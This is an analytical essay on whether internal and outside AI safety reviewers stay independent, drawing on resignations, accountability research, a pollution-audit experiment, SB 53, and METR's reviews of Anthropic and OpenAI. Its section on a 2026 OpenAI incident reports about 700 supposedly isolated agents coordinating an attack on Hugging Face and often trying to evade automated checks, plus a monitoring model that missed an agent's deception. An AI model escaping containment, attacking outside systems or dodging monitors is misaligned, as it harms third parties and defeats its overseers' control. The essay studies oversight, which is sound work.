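Dana would also struggle to show her skill to people outside the company. The SEC's cases are public, as are credit ratings and their later corrections, but Dana's best work may be in a confidential report. If she correctly warns that a model is dangerous and the company fixes it, nobody outside will know she was right. Companies could strengthen the incentive by naming reviewers in published assessments, although that would also make the reviewers easier to blame.

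Banning people from changing jobs could do more harm than good. Kempf suggests that a broad ban would weaken analysts' motivation to work hard more than a ban limited to firms they had recently rated. A rule that stopped safety reviewers from joining rivals would also make it riskier for them to object.

### Where did the leavers go?

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, led the team. In May 2024, both left and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike said publicly that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power.

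A few other safety staff left around the same time. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter in June saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. The article adds that they made few specific allegations, perhaps because of those agreements.

The best-known people who left had little trouble finding new work. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and the July petition still listed him there two years later. Sutskever started his own company, Safe Superintelligence. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, left for Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to focus on alignment. He is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines. Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, founded a non-profit that forecasts the future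 of AI.

In February 2026, researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week of each other (Barrett, *AI safety shake-up*, 2026). In September, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind moved into independent safety research (International Business Times, *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google*, 2026). Benton, who was going to METR, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic had avoided, partly through luck, an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

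Leike's case suggests that speaking out need not end a career, at least for a famous researcher whom a rival wants to hire. Benton's shows that someone can criticise the whole industry and still find serious work testing its models. But these are people whose next jobs made the news. Nobody seems to have published a record of where less prominent safety staff went, how long they looked for work or how much pay they gave up.

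Such stories probably make leaving look easier than it is, because reviewers who stayed after failing to find another job rarely write essays about it.

### What resignations can't show

People who resign in protest believe they have noticed a problem. Leike seems to have told OpenAI's leaders what he thought and been overruled, which is different from being captured. Benton complained about the pressure on all companies, which he could do without finding fault with any colleague's review. Their departures are useful evidence about how companies treat disagreement, but very weak evidence about the judgement of the people who stayed.

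An outsider can't tell from resignations whether the reviewers who didn't object had judged the risk well. Suppose two companies each have 100 safety reviewers, and at both, 10 object to a launch, management overrules them and five resign. At one company, the other 90 studied the evidence carefully and had good reason to think the model was safe. At the other, the 90 had grown so used to the builders' view that they missed the danger. Newspapers would report five resignations at each company.

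Resignations can also make a company's reviews more lenient without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 20 of the 100 reviewers are strict and would object to 80% of doubtful launches, while the other 80 would object to 40%. The average objection rate is 48%. If half of the strict reviewers leave, it falls to about 44%. It falls further if the company replaces them with people at least as lenient as the other 80.

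Staff who stay are not necessarily more lenient than those who leave. Some may think they can do more good by objecting from inside, as Hubinger seems to. Others may have honestly reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, and they may be right. People also leave for ordinary reasons, such as exhaustion or a better offer, and may only later describe their departure as a protest.

A better comparison would need data like that in the patent study, where Tabakovic and Wollmann had decisions by both the examiners who left and those who stayed, on applications that the office had assigned more or less at random. An AI company could record each reviewer's first judgement of an ambiguous test result, before any discussion with colleagues, and later check whether the reviewers who left had been stricter than those who stayed. It could also check whether those who stayed became more lenient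 over time. Only the company has the records to do this, and no leading developer appears to have published such a comparison.

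## Do public scrutiny and outside review protect internal judgement?

The records that could show whether reviewers have become more lenient belong to the company, so outsiders can check them only if the company agrees or the law requires it. But the prospect of a check may help even before one happens. The Argentine loan officers began reporting bad news when they expected a successor to open the file, even if the successor never came. Safety reviewers might also take more care, or speak up sooner, if they expected an outsider to read their raw results.

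### Knowing what the audience wants

Psychologists define "accountability" as the expectation that one may have to justify a judgement to others. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and found that accountability improves judgement only under certain conditions. People thought most self-critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. It also helped if the audience cared about accuracy and about how people had reached their opinions.

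People tend to tell an audience what it wants to hear when they know what that is. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked participants to explain their opinions on political questions to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose politics they did not know. Participants who knew the listener's politics shifted their stated opinions towards the listener's. Those who did not know considered more sides of the question. Participants who had already committed to a position mostly looked for reasons they had been right.

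Dana usually writes for her managers, who she knows would like to launch on time. If she had to justify the 44% figure to them, her report might become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. She would have more reason to consider every way of counting the six crashed runs if she had to justify the figure to an outside expert whose opinion of those runs she couldn't predict. But she would need to know about the expert before she opened the logs. If the expert got involved after the company had published the figure, she might simply defend it.

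An outside audience can also lead a reviewer to judge a model too harshly. If Dana knew that the expert always found AI alarming, she could avoid criticism by rating the model as more dangerous than it appeared from the logs.

Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability mainly reduces errors that come from too little thought. It can't give people knowledge they lack, so it won't help a reviewer notice an assumption that everyone in her field shares.

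### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Factories traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that compared 233 factories under new audit rules with 240 under the old ones.

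Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between factories. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which faced the heaviest penalties.

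Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the factories with the new rules, which suggests the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they couldn't tell how much each one contributed.

The Gujarat auditors probably misreported knowingly, since honest mistakes would not cluster just below a legal limit. The experiment is therefore better evidence that checks discourage people from hiding what they know than that they correct sincere leniency. A safety reviewer whose judgement had softened would be sincerely lenient, because she would think her report was already accurate.

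AI companies have only parts of this system. They choose and pay their in-house reviewers and decide which models the reviewers assess. Outside evaluators can be more financially independent. METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating an incident there in summer 2026, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. But OpenAI still decided whom to invite. No leading developer seems to pay reviewers for accuracy or to have outsiders repeat a random sample of the reviewers' work.

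Random selection matters because it stops the company from steering outsiders towards its best work. Suppose a safety employee makes 40 doubtful judgements in a year, five of them too lenient, and an outsider re-examines eight. A random eight would have about a 69% chance of including at least one of the lenient judgements, but the company could choose eight that include none.

### What the law requires and protects

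System cards give internal reviewers a large audience whose reactions they can't fully predict. METR and other critics could criticise Anthropic's survey of 16 staff in detail because the company had published a description of it. But a system card usually appears on release day, after the reviewers have committed to their judgements, and the company chooses how much of the evidence to include.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious safety incidents to the state. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, though the Act does not require them to use outside evaluators.

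SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that knew Dana's 44% was misleading could have broken the law. If she and her managers sincerely believed the figure, the company would probably have a defence.

The Act's whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If an employee shows in court that such a report contributed to their dismissal,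 the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Dana would find it hard to show that six crashed runs amounted to a danger on that scale. But the Act also protects reports that a developer has broken it, which can include failing to follow the developer's own published framework. She could therefore report that her company had ignored its 50% threshold. She would have less protection if she took her doubts to a journalist or an outside evaluator, because neither is on the list of recipients.

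The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report. This protection is broader than California's, but the leading developers do much of their safety work in the United States and Britain.

### METR agrees with Anthropic, but not with its reasons

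METR has publicly reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR read an unredacted version of the company's report and agreed.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 but found several weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning. It doubted that the company's tests were sensitive enough, partly because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour by Opus 4.6, so METR suspected that they might have missed more of the same kind.

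METR's May review of whether Opus 4.6 could automate research followed the same pattern. METR criticised the staff survey and objected that the company had overlooked a danger that could arise earlier, when AI substantially speeds up AI research but can't yet do all of it.

These reviews are some evidence against serious leniency at Anthropic, because outsiders who saw confidential material reached the same conclusions. But METR had information that Anthropic lacked at launch. In both 2026 reviews, its confidence rested partly on people having used Opus 4.6 for weeks or months without a disaster. Its agreement therefore does not show that Anthropic had enough evidence when it released the model.

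METR was also responding to an argument that Anthropic had written. A reader may accept how such an argument divides up the risks and overlook one it leaves out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* took a broader approach, studying the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part voluntarily.

Outside review seems to have improved both of Anthropic's 2026 reports, since the company prepared changes to them while METR was reviewing them. METR published separate reviews of the original and revised versions and recommended that readers use the reviews of the originals. If it had published only the reviews of the revised versions, the public might have seen just the improved argument and an outsider's approval of it.

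Anthropic doesn't always get an outside review. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trustees who choose most of the company's board had the power to request one for its August 2026 risk report but had not done so. He thought they should at least request one next time.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another began sharing messages. About 700 of them helped attack Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page account of the incident, and METR and the safety research organisation Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis.

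The outsiders and OpenAI's staff mostly agreed where they could compare impressions. Both thought that the agents had often tried to evade automated checks but had rarely reasoned about hiding from people. OpenAI also estimated how much of the agents' communication it had captured. Wijk and colleagues found this estimate consistent with their understanding, but they did not investigate it carefully.

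The inside and outside reports differed more in what they covered. OpenAI described events from before the attack to the days after it, while the outside reviewers worked almost entirely with data from one week. Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions, one of which the company had added. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or plans to prevent another incident. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and their task did not include checking its claims.

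So OpenAI alone answered some of the questions that mattered most for judging its staff. The agents had first breached the company's internet boundary on 26 May, and its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July. In a letter to the company, Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, pointed out that OpenAI let the tests continue each time. An outsider would want to know who saw those warnings, and whether they thought the activity was harmless or raised the alarm and were overruled.

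The outside reviewers improved the evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out gaps, and the company later supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. By the end, Wijk and colleagues estimated that they had just over 90% of the agents' activity on that board during the week. They found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming and spoke to nine of them in some depth.

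The investigators at OpenAI still had less access than METR thinks a thorough investigation requires. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar behaviour. Those at OpenAI could not run the main model behind the attack, which the company had deactivated.

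They also had to rely on one of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process). About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule this out.

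OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outsiders' report. The outsiders wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledged their own conflict of interest in a footnote. METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and they worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting and editing, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. Few reviewers describe a self-interest threat so openly. Their disclosure suggests that outsiders who are free to criticise a company may still soften their criticism.

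One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* blamed only OpenAI, for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral body with access and editorial independence similar to that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

### Letters from Congress

Legislators have asked some of the questions outside the investigators' brief. On 10 August, Casar (2026) and 28 other House members sent OpenAI a list of 23 questions and asked it to publish its logs of the incident. They asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the danger, and how it had responded.

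OpenAI replied on 31 August without releasing the logs. Casar called the response insufficient and complained that "hand-picked investigators" had received only six days of supervised access.

A week later, Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, asked whether OpenAI had restricted the outside investigation. He also asked for any recommendations by the board's safety committee that the company had rejected or failed to carry out. A full answer could show where OpenAI overruled safety advice, which system cards rarely disclose. But unlike a subpoena, a letter from a member of Congress doesn't legally require a company to answer.

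Public questions may make future reviewers more careful, since they now know that someone could ask what they personally advised. Knowing this could also make staff reluctant to put doubts in writing.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, Balesni had worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. When the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures.

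They dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting it in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but he said "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her the access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not completed her request to remove it (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

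On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information, a news site that had reported on how hard the model might be to monitor. They said the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak, and worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access. They urged the company to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, had made in September to let outside evaluators work inside it.

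OpenAI rejected their account. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also said that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

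OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo that it said a research leader had sent to staff the day before the letter appeared. The leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI has described the breaches only in general terms, perhaps to protect confidential information or the former employees' privacy. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret. But he argued that whether such a damaging step was justified depended heavily on the kind of information involved, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

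Both sides could also be partly right. A company can find real rule breaches and still enforce its rules more strictly against people it considers inconvenient. To find out, an independent reviewer would need to read the investigation file and compare the three with employees who broke the same rules but kept their jobs.

SB 53 may offer little protection in a case like this. It covers reports of danger or law-breaking to particular recipients, and a safety researcher who answers an evaluator's technical questions is usually just doing their job. The law might apply if one of the three had also made a protected report inside OpenAI, but their public statements focus on other matters.

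The effect on other staff depends on what they believe happened. If they think Korbak lost his job for helping METR, they may tell the next evaluator as little as possible, even if OpenAI dismissed him for something else. This could make outside reviews milder, because evaluators rely on insiders to tell them which records to request. The only public evidence of such an effect so far comes from the three themselves, who have an interest in the dispute.

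According to NPR, OpenAI said after the dismissals that it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. The work OpenAI describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* suggests that it hasn't shut them out, but doesn't show how freely staff now talk to the evaluators.

### The man who wrote the safety reports

David Robinson left OpenAI around the same time. He had led transparency work on its safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). 爱范儿 reports that he had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He therefore knew in detail how OpenAI explained its safety decisions to the public.

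In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, Robinson wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and wanted AI companies to operate as rigorously as nuclear power plants.

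Robinson mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures. A defender could add that a company can learn things from small failures that no test would reveal, but this argument holds only while the failures stay small.

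Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch, whose report it summarises, did not connect Robinson's resignation with the dismissals. Some online commenters questioned his motives. One suggested that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold.

Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, longer than most of its employees, and still criticised it. This is slight evidence against the idea that long service always makes staff less critical of their employer, though he published the essay only as he left.

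His complaint also suggests that lack of time can make reviewers lenient, regardless of loyalty or money. A reviewer may accept an engineer's explanation of six crashed runs because she doesn't have time to investigate it before the launch. System cards wouldn't reveal this, since they describe tests and results but rarely how long reviewers had to think about them.

### Who are the outside evaluators close to?

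METR and similar organisations need things that only AI companies can provide, such as unreleased models, internal records and time with staff. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models during the Hugging Face investigation. Wijk and colleagues valued this use at roughly $400,000 and could not have analysed so much data in six days without it.

An evaluator without a salary or equity from a company can still want to stay on good terms with it. In one online exchange, a critic argued that a researcher with privileged access to a company's models would probably want access again and might criticise the company less as a result. The researcher thought that having no job or shares there substantially reduced the conflict of interest, while the critic thought most of it remained. They agreed that their answers rested mostly on intuition, and no study seems to have settled the question.

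Some outside evaluators, including METR's founder and Benton, came from AI companies. They may have friends at the companies they assess, but Benton moved because he wanted to hold those companies accountable, so a past job does not always make an evaluator sympathetic.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, from the newsletter itbb, estimates that one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), directs 30% to 40% of all tracked AI safety research funding. Its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. The newsletter found no evidence that his job had influenced any grants, and it reports that METR has deliberately sought money from other funders.

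Its figures need some caution, because it describes a $37.8 billion pledge by Anthropic's founders as roughly seven times the $336 million that Coefficient Giving has distributed. The pledge is more than 100 times that amount.

These ties have not prevented METR from publishing serious criticism. It found Anthropic's evidence about automated research inadequate and listed the limits OpenAI had placed on METR's investigation. But readers can't see any criticisms that METR decided to leave out, or compare its reviews with those of an equally skilled group that didn't need future access.

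A law could make evaluators less dependent on the companies' goodwill. Blumenthal has proposed a bill that he says would require vigorous independent auditing, and evaluators would have less reason to worry about being invited back if companies had to admit them. A public agency could go further and copy the Gujarat experiment, assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a levy on developers. For now, so few organisations can test the most advanced models that each company would keep getting the same evaluators.
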